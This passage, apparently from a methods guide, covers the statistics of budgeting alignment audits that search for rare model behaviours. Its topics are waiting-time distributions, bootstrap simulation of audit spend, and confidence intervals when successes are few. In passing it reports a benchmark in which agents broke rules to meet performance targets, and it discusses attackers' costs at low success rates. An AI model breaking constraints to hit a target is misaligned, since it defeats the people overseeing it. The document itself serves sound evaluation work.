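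The auditor therefore faces the same decision after 40 failures as at the start. If an example was worth an expected cost of $77 then, it still is, provided the auditor has the money. The money already spent can't be recovered, and the failures don't make the next sample more likely to succeed, just as ten roulette spins without black don't make black more likely on the next.

Giving up early doesn't lower the average number of audits per success. Suppose the auditor abandons every search after 40 audits and starts a new one. Each search then uses 25.5 audits on average and succeeds 63.7% of the time, so the average is still 40 audits per success. Any other limit gives the same result. Hoos and Stützle make the equivalent point about their programs, which have no best time to stop and restart when run times are exponential. Limiting the length of a single audit is different, because a conversation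 that has gone badly for 20 turns may well be less likely to succeed than a new one.

All of this assumes that the auditor knows *p*. In practice *p* is an estimate, and a long run of failures is evidence that the estimate was too high. Suppose the auditor initially thinks *p* is equally likely to be 2.5% or 1%. The expected wait is then the average of 40 and 100 audits, which is 70. Forty failures in a row have a 36% probability if *p* is 2.5% and a 67% probability if it is 1%, so after 40 failures the probability of the lower value rises to about 65%, and the expected remaining wait rises to 79 audits. After 119 failures, the probability of the lower value is about 86%, and the expected remaining wait is 92 audits.

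The target has not become harder to elicit during those 119 audits, but the failures suggest that it was always harder to elicit than the auditor estimated. This is the opposite of the gambler's intuition that a success must be close. One simple way to account for the failures is to add them to the records and estimate again. In the worked example, another 40 failures lower the estimate of *p* from 5 in 200 to 5 in 240, or 2.1%, and raise the estimated mean wait to 48 audits.

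### Choosing between the mean, the median and a high percentile

Hoos and Stützle argue that the right measure of a random search depends on how the search will be used. Without a time limit, the mean may be enough for a rough description. With a fixed limit, they call the mean "basically meaningless" and recommend the probability of finishing within the limit. If the value of a solution declines gradually over time, the full distribution of running times is needed. The same reasoning applies to audit budgets.

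The mean is the right figure for planning many searches, because the total number of audits is roughly the number of searches times the mean. The median gives too low a total. Forty searches at *p* = 2.5% need 1,600 audits on average, but forty times the median is only 1,120, and 1,120 audits have about a 2% chance of producing forty successes.

The median describes a typical single search, so it is useful for estimating how many audits the next one will take. After that many audits, there is an even chance of having found an example. The median is a poor basis for a budget because half of all searches exceed it.

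A high percentile suits a budget that can't be increased later, for instance when the auditor has only one week of access to a model before its release. At *p* = 2.5%, 119 audits give a 95% chance of success. About every 28 audits halve the remaining risk of finding nothing, so each audit reduces that risk by less than the one before. It takes 91 audits to bring the risk down to 10% and another 91 to bring it down to 1%.

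The organisation has to set aside a large reserve but usually gets most of it back, because the auditor stops at the first success. An auditor allowed to run up to 119 audits uses 38 on average, and one allowed to run up to 182 uses just under 40. Multiplying these counts by the average cost of an audit converts them to dollars, though the result is only approximate when some audits cost several times as much as others.

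Publishing only a mean makes it hard for others to set such a budget. Hoos and Stützle give the example of a program whose run time has a mean and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 100 seconds each. Someone who knows only the mean must let it run for 10,000 seconds to guarantee a 99% chance of a solution. Knowing the standard deviation as well reduces this to 1,100 seconds, and knowing that the distribution is exponential reduces it to 460. For audits at *p* = 2.5%, someone who knows only the mean would have to budget for 4,000 audits. If audits are independent with a constant *p*, 182 are enough. A budget based on a high percentile depends on that assumption more heavily than the mean does.

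### Does a 1% success rate mean "$100–$200"?

Irregular holds that a success rate of 1% implies much less danger than the phrase "a success would likely cost $100-$200". At $1 a run, where the average spend is $100, the geometric law shows how likely each range is:

| Spend until the first success | Share of searches |
|---|---|
| $100 or less | 63.4% |
| More than $100, up to $200 | 23.2% |
| More than $200 | 13.4% |

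The median search costs $69, so a success would probably cost less than $100. The middle half of searches cost between $29 and $138, and the quoted range covers fewer than a quarter of them all.

The phrase may be meant only as a rough order of magnitude, with a margin above the average, which would be reasonable. The error doesn't weaken Irregular's case. If the point is that low success rates make an attack look harder than it is, a typical price of $69 supports that point better than $100–$200 does. But about one search in seven would cost more than $200, so that figure is not a ceiling.

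The low percentiles also matter to a defender. One search in ten succeeds within $11, so if many attackers try independently, some will succeed for very little money. An auditor worries instead about expensive searches, since 5% cost more than $299. It would be more accurate to say that a success has an even chance of costing $69 or less and a 95% chance of costing $299 or less than to give only the average.

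### When one example is not enough

An auditor may want several examples, perhaps to train a monitor or to see whether the behaviour takes different forms. Let *r* be the number of successes wanted and *V* the number of audits needed to reach them. After each success the wait for the next one starts afresh, so *V* is the sum of *r* independent waiting times. Its distribution is called the negative binomial:

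$$P(V = n) = \binom{n-1}{r-1}\,p^r(1-p)^{n-r}.$$

The last audit must be a success, and the binomial coefficient counts the ways to place the other *r* − 1 successes among the *n* − 1 audits before it. As Random's *The Negative Binomial Distribution* shows, the means and variances of the separate waits add up, which gives

$$E[V] = \frac{r}{p}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{\sqrt{r(1-p)}}{p}.$$

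Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives a relative spread of √((1 − *p*)/*r*), or about 1/√*r* when *p* is small. For a single success the standard deviation is nearly as large as the mean itself. For four successes it is about half the mean, since a long wait for one of them often coincides with short waits for others. These are the figures at *p* = 2.5%:

| Successes wanted | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | 95th percentile ÷ mean | Relative spread |
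|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 28 | 119 | 2.98 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 160 | 147 | 308 | 1.93 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 400 | 387 | 625 | 1.56 | 0.31 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 987 | 1,346 | 1.35 | 0.20 |

As *r*, the number of successes sought, grows, the median moves towards the mean and the distribution approaches a symmetric bell curve. Random gives an example with a 2% success probability and four successes, for which the mean is 200 trials. The probability of finishing within the mean is 57%, compared with 64% when only one success is needed. To be 95% sure of finishing, an auditor who wants 25 examples can therefore allow about a third more trials than the average, whereas one who wants a single example must allow three times the average.

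The 1/√*r* rule also applies when the number of samples is fixed and the number of successes varies. Xun and colleagues drew the same number of replies to every prompt and considered only combinations of prompt and behaviour with at least 500 successes. That kept the relative standard error of each estimated probability below 5%, consistent with 1/√500, or 4.5%.

Pooling can also let a developer who needs one example on each of forty tasks reserve far fewer audits. If every task has the same *p* of 2.5%, the total number of audits follows the negative binomial distribution with *r* = 40, and a shared budget of about 2,030 audits gives a 95% chance of completing all forty searches. Giving each task its own limit of 119 audits would reserve 4,760, but the chance that all forty succeed would be only 13%, because each search has a 5% risk of failure and audits left over from one task cannot be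 used on another.

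## Bootstrapping recorded audits to obtain the distribution of spend

Multiplying a percentile of the number of audits by the average cost per audit gives only a rough percentile of spend, because the audits in any one search may be cheaper or more expensive than average. An auditor who has recorded costs and verdicts can get a better estimate by simulating whole searches from the records. This is a form of bootstrapping, which estimates variation by repeatedly sampling existing data with replacement.

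### Simulating a search

The simulation has five steps:

1. Draw one recorded audit at random, with the same chance for every record.
2. Add its cost to a running total, then put the record back.
3. If the audit was a failure, draw again. If it was a success, write down the total and end the search.
4. Repeat the first three steps until there are 10,000 totals.
5. Sort the totals and read off the mean, the median and any other percentile.

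In the worked example, let records 1 to 150 be the short failures, 151 to 195 the long failures and 196 to 200 the successes. Three simulated searches might run as follows (the draws are invented, like the data):

| Search | Records drawn | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83, 160, 12, 147, 198 | $1 + $5 + $1 + $1 + $2 = $10 |
| B | 200 | $2 |
| C | 44 short failures and 12 long ones in some order, then 196 | $44 + $60 + $2 = $106 |

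Search C would probably include some records more than once, which is allowed. The three searches cost $39 on average, about half the expected spend of $77, because none of them was very long.

Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, use this procedure to compare numerical optimisation programs, which look for the lowest value of a mathematical function. They typically have about 15 recorded runs of a program on a problem, and some never reach the target value. They draw runs with replacement until they get one that succeeded, add up the lengths of all the runs drawn, and repeat this a hundred or even a thousand times. They call the method "simulated restarts". It needs at least one recorded success, since otherwise the drawing would never stop.

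No published alignment audit seems to bootstrap the spend to a first success, although researchers have used the parts of this method separately. *Audit tools of the trade* resamples the judge's scores 10,000 times to put intervals around their averages. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, adds up the cost of repeated attempts until one succeeds or the attempts run out. It also uses a bootstrap, but for a separate analysis of why agents fail.

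### What the simulation gives

The costs in the worked example are all whole dollars, so it's possible to calculate the exact distribution that the simulation approximates. Let *g*(*k*) be the probability that the failures in a search cost *k* dollars in total. A search has no failures with probability *g*(0) = 0.025. Otherwise it begins with a short failure, which leaves *k* − 1 dollars for the rest, or with a long one, which leaves *k* − 5. Hence

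$$g(k) = 0.75\,g(k-1) + 0.225\,g(k-5),$$

where *g* is zero for negative amounts. Adding $2 for the success gives the spend. The last column below comes from this formula, and the column before it from multiplying the audit count by $1.925.

| Share of searches that have ended | Audits | Audits × average cost | Spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12 | $23 | $22 |
| 50% | 28 | $54 | $53 |
| 75% | 55 | $106 | $107 |
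| 90% | 91 | $175 | $177 |
| 95% | 119 | $229 | $230 |
| 99% | 182 | $350 | $353 |

The shortcut works well here, but it can be very inaccurate when successes are expensive. The same totals give the chance of finding an example within a given budget. A budget of $50 would be enough in 48% of searches, $100 in 73% and $200 in 93%.

The mean spend can be calculated without simulation. Each draw has a success probability of exactly 5/200 and an average cost of $385/200, so by Wald's identity the mean is the total cost divided by the number of successes, $385/5 = $77. Hansen and colleagues report the same ratio for their programs as "average runtime". A simulated mean far from this ratio usually indicates a bug in the code.

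Estimates from 10,000 simulated searches will differ slightly from the exact values. The standard error is about $0.8 for the mean and the median, so a simulated median of $52 or $54 would be normal. It is about $3.3 for the 95th percentile, which depends on far fewer searches. With only 100 simulated searches, these errors would be ten times as large, and the estimated 95th percentile could easily be $30 too high or too low.

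Hansen and colleagues suggest reducing this noise by taking the first record of each search in rotation instead of at random. With 10,000 searches and 200 records, each record would come first exactly 50 times. This helps a lot when most runs succeed, because a search then often ends after one record. In the worked example it would cut the variance of the simulated mean by only 2.5%, so running more searches is simpler.

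Running more simulated searches adds no information about the target model. The simulation treats the observed success rate of 2.5% as exact, although it is based on only five successes. The simulated spread therefore reflects chance variation in a future search but not uncertainty about the true success rate *p*, which needs to be handled separately.

### Keeping cost and verdict together

Each draw has to take a whole record, with its cost and its verdict. Drawing the verdict and the cost from separate lists can distort the distribution of spend. Checking the mean spend would not reveal the mistake, because separate draws leave it unchanged, along with the success rate and the average cost.

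In the worked example, the rest of the distribution hardly changes because successes cost about as much as the average failure. Suppose instead that each success had cost $50, which raises the expected spend to $125. Every search must then cost at least $50. But with separate draws, 36% of simulated searches would cost less than that, because the simulation often assigns a failure's cost to the successful audit and $50 to some of the failures. The standard deviation of spend would be $133 instead of the correct $77.

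Recorded runs often show a link between cost and outcome. On Irregular's network challenge, successful runs cost a small fraction of what failures did. Ming, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*, found a similar gap. Their system, PACE, watches an agent carry out a task on a screen, such as adding a calendar event, and tries to write a program that does the same job more cheaply. An attempt to write the program can use many tokens and still fail. With one of the three models they tested, a DeepSeek model, the median failed attempt cost 1.7 million tokens and the median successful one 259,000. (They weight tokens by price, so these figures measure cost.)

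Those attempts covered different tasks, so the gap may exist only because harder tasks cost more and fail more often. The same model attempted one task, adding a contact, three times. It failed twice and succeeded once, and one failure cost less than the success while the other cost more. Three attempts are too few to tell whether failure itself is expensive on that task.

Ignoring the link between an attempt's cost and whether it succeeds can lead to poor decisions. PACE estimates the cost of obtaining a working program by adding the cost of one success to the expected cost of the failures before it. When Ming and colleagues made it use the cost of a success for each failure, its average cost rose by 23% (95% interval 19–28%) in simulations on recorded task sequences.

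In their own bootstrap, Ming and colleagues resample whole task inputs, so that each input's agent cost, program cost and record of whether the program worked stay together. In one comparison, a program for deleting notes worked on 29 of 30 inputs and saved an estimated 95.2% of the agent's cost. The 95% interval ran from 88.1% to 98.9%, because a resample can contain the one failed input several times or not at all. This example measures a saving rather than the spend of a search, but the same rule applies to audits.

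### Why the records go back

Someone simulating a search might be tempted to shuffle the 200 records and go through them in order until the first success. This is drawing without replacement, and it makes searches look too cheap. The five successes divide the 195 failures into six groups: one before the first success, four between successes and one after the last. By symmetry the groups have the same average size, 195/6 or 32.5 failures. The mean wait is then 33.5 audits instead of 40, and the mean spend is

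$$32.5 \times \$1.923 + \$2 = \$64.50$$

instead of $77.

This happens because each failure removed from the pile makes a success more likely on the next draw. After 100 failures, five of the remaining 100 records are successes, so the chance has doubled to 5%. After 195 failures, success is certain. In a real search the chance stays at 2.5%. Shuffling reduces the high percentiles even more than the mean. 95% of shuffled searches end within 90 audits, compared with 119 when each record goes back in the pile after it is drawn.

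The error is largest when successes are few. Shuffling *n* records with *s* successes gives a mean wait of (*n* + 1)/(*s* + 1), while drawing with replacement gives *n*/*s*. For 200 audits with a single success, shuffling would lower the mean wait from 200 to about 100, but with 50 successes it would lower it by only about 1.5%.

Shuffling is useful for estimating pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which evaluators often report. A common method is to draw *k* records without replacement from a larger set. Averaged over all the data sets an evaluator might have collected, this gives the right answer for any *k* up to the number of records, while drawing with replacement gives a figure that is slightly too low. In the worked example, the two methods give similar results for 28 audits (53% shuffled, 51% with replacement) and differ more for 119 (99% and 95%). But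 to simulate searches at a stated success rate, the auditor has to draw with replacement. A set of 200 shuffled records can't represent a search of 250 audits, and the chance of success rises as failures are drawn from the set, so it doesn't match any fixed *p*.

Drawing with replacement also lets simulated searches run longer than the data set. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates the probability of rare model outputs, uses 64,000 stored outputs to simulate budgets of up to 256,000. The paper warns that the result can be misleading if the stored outputs are missing some of the rare events. In the worked example, fewer than 1% of simulated searches run past 200 audits, so the mean and the 95th percentile depend little on searches longer than the data set.

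### How much of the spread comes from uneven costs

Spend varies between searches because both the number of audits and the cost of each audit vary. To separate these two sources of variation, let *M* be the number of failures in a search. The cost of a failure has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the cost of a success has mean μₛ and standard deviation σₛ. Given *M* = *m*, the expected spend is μₛ + *m*μ and the variance is σₛ² + *m*σ².

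The law of total variance gives the overall variance as the variance of the first expression plus the average of the second. The mean of *M* is (1 − *p*)/*p* and its variance is (1 − *p*)/*p*², so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{spend}) = \underbrace{\frac{1-p}{p^2}\,\mu^2}_{\text{waiting time}} + \underbrace{\frac{1-p}{p}\,\sigma^2}_{\text{uneven failures}} + \underbrace{\sigma_s^2}_{\text{uneven successes}}.$$

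Dividing the term for uneven failures by the term for waiting time gives

$$p\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2} = p \times \text{CV}^2,$$

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of a failure's cost divided by its mean. When *p* is small, failure costs have to be very uneven before they matter much. Extra costs in some audits tend to cancel out against savings in others over a long search, while nothing cancels out the length of the search itself.

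In the worked example, a failure costs $1.923 on average with a standard deviation of $1.685, so the CV is 0.88 and the ratio is 0.025 × 0.768 = 0.0192. The variance of spend is 5,880 squared dollars. Waiting time contributes 5,769 of this, and variation in the cost of failures contributes 111, or about 2% of the total. Successes contribute nothing because they all cost $2. The standard deviation of spend is $76.7, and it would be $76.0 if every failure cost $1.923.

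Measured costs suggest that variation in cost between runs often adds little to the variance of total spend. Ming and colleagues measured an agent's cost over 30 inputs for six combinations of task and model, and report coefficients of variation (CVs) from 0.10 to 1.04. At a success probability of 2.5%, even a CV of 1.04 would add less than 3% to the variance caused by the number of runs needed. These CVs are only a rough guide because they include successful runs as well as failures.

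This gives some support to a simplification in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026). The paper compares an elaborate system for improving programs with a cheap alternative, sampling many independent programs. It resamples from 2,000 such programs to see how often the cheap method would do as well for the same money, but assigns each program the average cost, on the grounds that the differences are small. An auditor could also use the average cost when successes are rare, failure costs are fairly even, and successes cost about as much as failures.

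There are three situations in which an auditor should not ignore cost variation:

- **A few audits cost far more than the rest.** Suppose a fault had let one of the 150 short failures run on until it cost $301. The CV of failure costs would rise to 6.2, and cost variation would supply almost half of the variance. The mean spend would go from $77 to $137, but the median only from $53 to $59, because five out of six simulated searches would end without ever drawing that record.
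- **Success is common.** At *p* = 50% with the same failure costs, the ratio is 0.38, and uneven failures supply 28% of the variance. When a search contains only one or two audits, the price of each one matters.
- **Successes cost much more than failures.** If each success cost $50, the correct median would be $101 and the 95th percentile $278. Multiplying the audit counts by the new average of $3.125 would give $88 and $372. The shortcut spreads the cost of the success over the whole search, so it makes short searches too cheap and long ones too expensive. If the cost of a success also varies, σₛ² adds to the spread.

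The simulation can only reproduce recorded costs, so in the worked example no simulated audit can cost more than $5. If one real audit in a thousand costs $300, then 200 records have an 82% chance of containing none, in which case the simulation would omit that cost. *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a study of what reasoning models cost to use, acknowledges this limitation in its own bootstrap, treating its 30 test items as too few to estimate a 99th percentile of cost.

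The recorded costs also depend on the turn limit, as Hansen and colleagues note for the stopping rules of their programs. An auditor who plans to use a lower limit can adjust the old records before simulating. Stopping every invented audit at $2, which lowers the mean spend to $50, would give a median of $35 and a 95th percentile of $147. The records can't be adjusted to a higher limit, because nobody knows how the conversations would have continued.

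### Resampling by task

So far we have treated each record as independent evidence. That is reasonable if all the audits came from one task, or if each came from a task drawn at random. But auditors often run the same few tasks many times, and audits on the same task tend to resemble each other. Ten failures on one task are then weaker evidence about a new task than one failure on each of ten tasks.

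The usual remedy is to resample tasks instead of audits. If there are 20 tasks, the auditor draws 20 with replacement and includes all of a task's audits, with their costs and verdicts, each time that task is drawn. The auditor then calculates the total cost per success for the resampled set, or simulates searches from it, and repeats the procedure many times. The variation between resampled sets shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks happened to be in the data.

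Suppose that the 200 invented audits consisted of ten audits on each of 20 tasks, and that we resample whole tasks. If the five successes came from five different tasks, only 0.3% of resampled sets would contain no success, close to the 0.6% from resampling individual audits. If all five came from a single task, 36% of resampled sets would miss that task and contain no success. Total spend per success is $77 in both cases, but in the second case the estimate depends entirely on one task.

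*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether agents break rules to meet a performance target in 40 scenarios. Each scenario has two versions, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only gives it a reason to. The bootstrap resamples the scenarios 10,000 times, keeping both versions of each together. GPT-5.5 misbehaved in 21.2% of its 80 runs, with a 95% interval from 10.0% to 33.8%. The standard formula would give about 12% to 30% for 80 independent runs and about 9% to 34% for 40. The bootstrap interval is close to the one for 40 runs, so the second run of each scenario added little information.

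Resampling by task is also useful for comparing methods. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four designs of tool-using agent with three models on the same tasks. Each of their 10,000 resamples keeps a task's results together across every design and model. An auditor could compare the cost per success of two elicitation methods in the same way, calculating the difference within each resample so that both methods face the same mix of easy and hard tasks. Rezaeian and colleagues caution that their intervals describe variation across tasks, not how much results would change if they ran the same task again.

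Whether to pool audits from different tasks depends on the search the auditor is planning. If each new audit will use a task drawn from the same collection, the simulation can draw from all the records together, and resampling by task only shows how certain the result is. If the search will stay on one task, the simulation should first pick a task and then draw only from that task's records. Some tasks will have no recorded success, so this version needs a spending limit to make it stop.

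Hansen and colleagues pool runs on different versions of a mathematical problem, such as versions with the optimum in different places, and treat the runs as repetitions. They never pool problems with different numbers of variables. They acknowledge that the result is harder to interpret when the versions differ in difficulty, and that one very hard version can dominate the average. By analogy, an auditor might pool several wordings of one scenario but should be reluctant to pool scenarios that test different behaviours.

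Some auditors learn from one attempt to the next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that change the task or environment, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. Shuffling single audits from such a series could separate an attempt from the earlier ones that informed it, so the bootstrap should resample whole series in their original order. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* does this for a method in which later programs build on earlier ones. It picks a recorded series at random, follows it from the start until the budget or the series runs out, and moves on to another series if there is money left. With only two or three recorded series, there is very little to resample, however many audits each one contains.

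## Confidence bands when successes are few or absent

The 2.5% success probability in the worked example is based on only five successes in 200 audits, and another 200 audits of the same target could easily have produced three or eight. A cost range that ignores this uncertainty will be too narrow, by an amount that depends on what the range is meant to describe.

### Three ranges for one budget

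Suppose first that *p* really is 2.5%. The cost of the next search still varies by chance, with a 2.5th percentile of $2 and a 97.5th percentile of $283.

The estimated average cost over many searches is $77. Because *p* may be higher or lower than 2.5%, the 95% interval for that average runs from about $34 to $236. The interval does not account for luck within a single search.

Someone who has only the 200 records and wants to predict the cost of one search faces both kinds of uncertainty. A double simulation combines them:

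1. Draw 200 records with replacement to make a new data set.
2. Simulate one search from the new data set, in the same way as before, and write down its total.
3. Return to step 1 and make another data set.
4. After 10,000 rounds, sort the totals and read off the percentiles.

Each search now has its own success probability, which might be 1.5% in one round and 4% in the next. Simulating all the searches from the original records would give the same range as for a known *p*. Recording each new data set's total cost per success, without simulating a search, would show only the uncertainty of the average.

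| What the range describes | 95% range | Effect of more records |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of the next search if *p* is exactly 2.5% | $2 to $283 | None |
| The average cost of many searches | $34 to $236 | It narrows towards a single figure |
| The cost of the next search, given only these records | $2 to about $500 | It narrows towards the range for a known *p* |

The ranges for the cost of the next search and for the average cost happen to have similar widths here, so confusing them would make little visible difference. But with 2,000 audits and 50 successes at the same average cost, the interval for the average would narrow to $59–$103, while the next search could still cost from $2 to $283.

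Allowing for uncertainty about *p* raises the median number of audits needed to find an example only from 28 to 30, but it has a large effect on the longest searches. The 95th percentile rises from 119 audits (costing $230) to 180 (about $350), and the 99th from 182 to about 480 (more than $900). An auditor who wants a 95% chance of finding an example, and has no better information than these records, should therefore set aside about $350.

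### An exact interval for the average

The interval from $34 to $236 comes from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It finds the values of *p* that would make the observed result just barely plausible. If *X* is the number of successes in 200 audits, the two ends of the 95% interval satisfy

$$P(X \ge 5 \mid p_{\text{low}}) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le 5 \mid p_{\text{high}}) = 0.025.$$

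With a success probability of 0.82%, five or more successes would turn up in only 2.5% of such data sets. With 5.74%, five or fewer would turn up equally rarely. Dividing the average cost per audit by each end converts the interval to money, and the ends change places because a lower *p* means a higher cost:

$$\frac{\$1.925}{0.0574} \approx \$34, \qquad \frac{\$1.925}{0.0082} \approx \$236.$$

The result is lopsided. The true average could be $43 below the estimate or $159 above it.

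This conversion treats the average cost per audit as exact, but this is also an estimate. Its standard error is about 6% of its value, compared with 44% for the estimate of *p*, so it adds only about 2% to the variance.

Other methods give different intervals from the same records. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared several on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. The usual method takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors and relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap was also poorly calibrated in small samples. The Wilson interval did better, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all values of *p* as equally likely. The Wilson interval includes every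 *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from that *p* instead of the observed rate.

| Method, for 5 successes in 200 | 95% interval for *p* | Expected spend at $1.925 an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate ± 1.96 standard errors | 0.3% to 4.7% | $41 to $573 |
| Bootstrap percentiles | 0.5% to 5.0% | $39 to $385 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.8% to 5.7% | $34 to $236 |
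| Wilson | 1.1% to 5.7% | $34 to $179 |
| Bayesian, all values equally likely at first | 1.1% to 5.7% | $34 to $175 |

The methods roughly agree on the lower limit for the average number of samples a search needs, but their upper limits differ by a factor of three. This average is the reciprocal of the success probability, so when the probability is low, a small absolute error in it changes the average a lot.

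Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. But their simulations drew true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so only about one in twenty was below 5%. Good average performance in those simulations is weak evidence about performance at rates of 1% or 2%. Clopper–Pearson guarantees that at least 95% of its intervals contain the true rate, whatever that rate is. An auditor who would rather reserve too much money than too little has a good reason to accept the extra width.

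More data helps, but slowly. If audits kept succeeding at 2.5% and costing $1.925 each, the Clopper–Pearson interval would narrow as follows:

| Audits | Successes | Cost of the audits | 95% interval for expected spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | $77 | $15 to $3,042 |
| 200 | 5 | $385 | $34 to $236 |
| 800 | 20 | $1,540 | $50 to $126 |
| 2,000 | 50 | $3,850 | $59 to $103 |

An auditor who needs only one example should not spend $3,850 to estimate the cost of a $77 search. The larger data sets are worth collecting only for someone who plans many searches or wants to compare two methods.

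All these intervals assume independent audits with the same *p*, so they are too narrow when the successes cluster in a few tasks.

### A band around the whole curve

An auditor with a fixed budget needs to know the chance of finding an example before the money runs out. For a spend of *s* dollars and an average cost of *c* per audit, that chance is approximately

$$F(s) = 1-(1-p)^{s/c}.$$

Evaluating the formula at the estimated *p* gives a curve, and evaluating it at the two ends of the Clopper–Pearson interval gives a confidence band around the curve.

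| Budget | Audits | Estimated chance of at least one success | 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 26 | 48% | 19% to 79% |
| $77 | 40 | 64% | 28% to 91% |
| $100 | 52 | 73% | 35% to 95% |
| $200 | 104 | 93% | 57% to 99.8% |
| $400 | 208 | 99.5% | 82% to more than 99.9% |

At $77, the estimated average cost, the true chance of success could be anywhere from just over one in four to nine in ten. Allowing for variation in the recorded costs changes the estimate by less than half a percentage point. The same curves give an estimated budget of 119 audits for a 95% chance of success, or $229 at the average price. The budget would be 51 audits ($98) at the high end of the interval for *p* and 366 audits ($705) at the low end.

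A 95% confidence band can be pointwise or simultaneous. A pointwise band has a 95% chance of containing the true value at any single budget chosen in advance. A simultaneous band has a 95% chance of containing the true curve at every budget at once, so it is usually wider. An auditor whose budget is already fixed at $100 needs only a pointwise band, but one who looks at the whole curve before picking a budget needs a simultaneous band.

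The band in the table provides both, because once the average cost is fixed, the whole curve depends only on *p*. The true curve lies inside the band at every budget if the true *p* lies inside its interval, and outside the band otherwise.

This no longer holds when the band also reflects uncertainty about costs. The auditor could calculate a curve from each resampled data set and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles at each budget, but this gives only a pointwise band, which applies to each budget separately and not to the whole curve. The same problem arises with several target models: if four models each have an independent 95% interval, the chance that all four intervals contain the true values is about 81%.

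In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) uses a common remedy to build joint intervals for four agent configurations. For each resample, Huang measures how many standard deviations each configuration's result lies from its original estimate and keeps the largest of the four distances. The 95th percentile of these largest distances sets the width of all four intervals. An auditor could do the same for a list of budgets.

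Huang tested the method on 64 simulated data sets with known answers. All four intervals contained their true values in 54 of them (84%), short of the 95% target. The 95% range for the true rate is 73% to 92%, which is still below the target, so a 95% label on a bootstrap band needs checking. Huang did not establish the cause of the shortfall. The simulated data had 164 tasks with four attempts each, and most attempts succeeded, so the test doesn't show how the method performs for rare behaviours.

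### Resamples without a success

The bootstrap has a more basic difficulty when successes are few. A resample of 200 audits might include none of the recorded successes, and dividing its total cost by zero gives an infinite expected spend. With *k* recorded successes among *n* audits, the probability of such a resample is

$$\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)^n \approx e^{-k}.$$

The relative width of the confidence band depends almost entirely on the number of successes, so a larger data set narrows the band only if it contains more of them. The table shows the effect for 200 audits that cost $385 in total, with every audit assigned the average cost for simplicity.

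| Recorded successes | Resamples with no success | Upper end of the 95% bootstrap interval | Upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.7% | Infinite | $15,208 |
| 2 | 13.4% | Infinite | $1,587 |
| 3 | 4.9% | Infinite | $620 |
| 4 | 1.8% | $385 | $352 |
| 5 | 0.6% | $385 | $236 |

The upper end of a 95% interval is the 97.5th percentile of the resampled estimates, so it is infinite when more than 2.5% of resamples contain no successes. With four or five recorded successes, the upper end is finite but crude, because a resample with one success gives an estimate of $385, a resample with two gives about $193, and no estimate can fall in between.

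The same problem affects the double simulation, because a search from a data set without successes would never end. The program should record an infinite total for such a search and move on. This happens in 0.6% of rounds in the worked example, so the 95th and 99th percentiles are still finite. But the mean is infinite, so the auditor should not report the average of the finite totals as the mean.

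An analyst may want to delete the infinite results because the software then returns an ordinary interval. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) excludes every resample with no positive case when testing intervals for the accuracy of text classifiers. Because those tests used true proportions of 50% or more, few resamples could have lacked a positive case, and excluding them did little harm.

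Deleting resamples that contain no success can be very misleading in a search for a rare behaviour. Suppose only one of the 200 audits had succeeded, giving an estimated average cost of $385. About 37% of resamples would contain no success, and deleting them would leave a 95% interval of $96 to $385. Every remaining resample has at least one success, so none can give an estimate above $385. The interval therefore excludes the possibility that the true average cost is higher and the auditor was lucky to find even one example. The Clopper–Pearson interval runs from $70 to about $15,200.

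Anglin also proposes adding one invented success and one invented failure to the records before resampling. In the classifier tests, this adjustment was more accurate than the plain bootstrap, as were the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals. But it moves the estimate towards 50%, which makes a rare behaviour look more common. In the worked example, it would raise the estimate of *p* from 5 in 200 to 6 in 202 and lower the expected spend from $77 to $65. It also doesn't prevent infinite results, because if the records contained no real success, 37% of the resamples would leave out the invented one.

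Huang withholds an interval if even one resample gives an infinite or undefined result, rather than deleting such resamples. The interval was for the cost of each extra task completed by allowing a fourth attempt, which is undefined when a resample contains no task that a fourth attempt could add. Among 20,000 resamples for each of four agent configurations, 905, 5, 0 and 113 gave no finite result, so Huang reported an interval for only the third.

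This rule avoids false precision but discards useful information, since five failures in 20,000 resamples could hardly move a 97.5th percentile. The auditor could instead rank the infinite results above all finite ones and read off the percentiles as usual. If more than 2.5% of the results are infinite, as with 905 infinite results (4.5%), the auditor can report a lower limit and leave the upper end open, as in "at least $96". This only works when a failed resample clearly means an infinite cost, as it does for spend per success.

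Even when no resample fails, bootstrap intervals for yes-or-no results are often too narrow. In the simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), they contained the true value 69% of the time with 15 results and 91% with 100, against the usual target of 95%. This coverage averaged 82.5% and was 16.6% in the worst case. Three refined versions of the bootstrap did little better, with averages between 82% and 85%. With fewer than about ten successes, the auditor should take the uncertainty in *p* from a Clopper–Pearson or Wilson interval and use the bootstrap mainly for uneven costs.

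### What zero successes can establish

If all 200 audits had failed, no simulated search could end, and a bootstrap interval for *p* would run from 0 to 0. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) describes the same problem for comparisons between language models and warns that observing no variation in a sample does not prove that the population has none.

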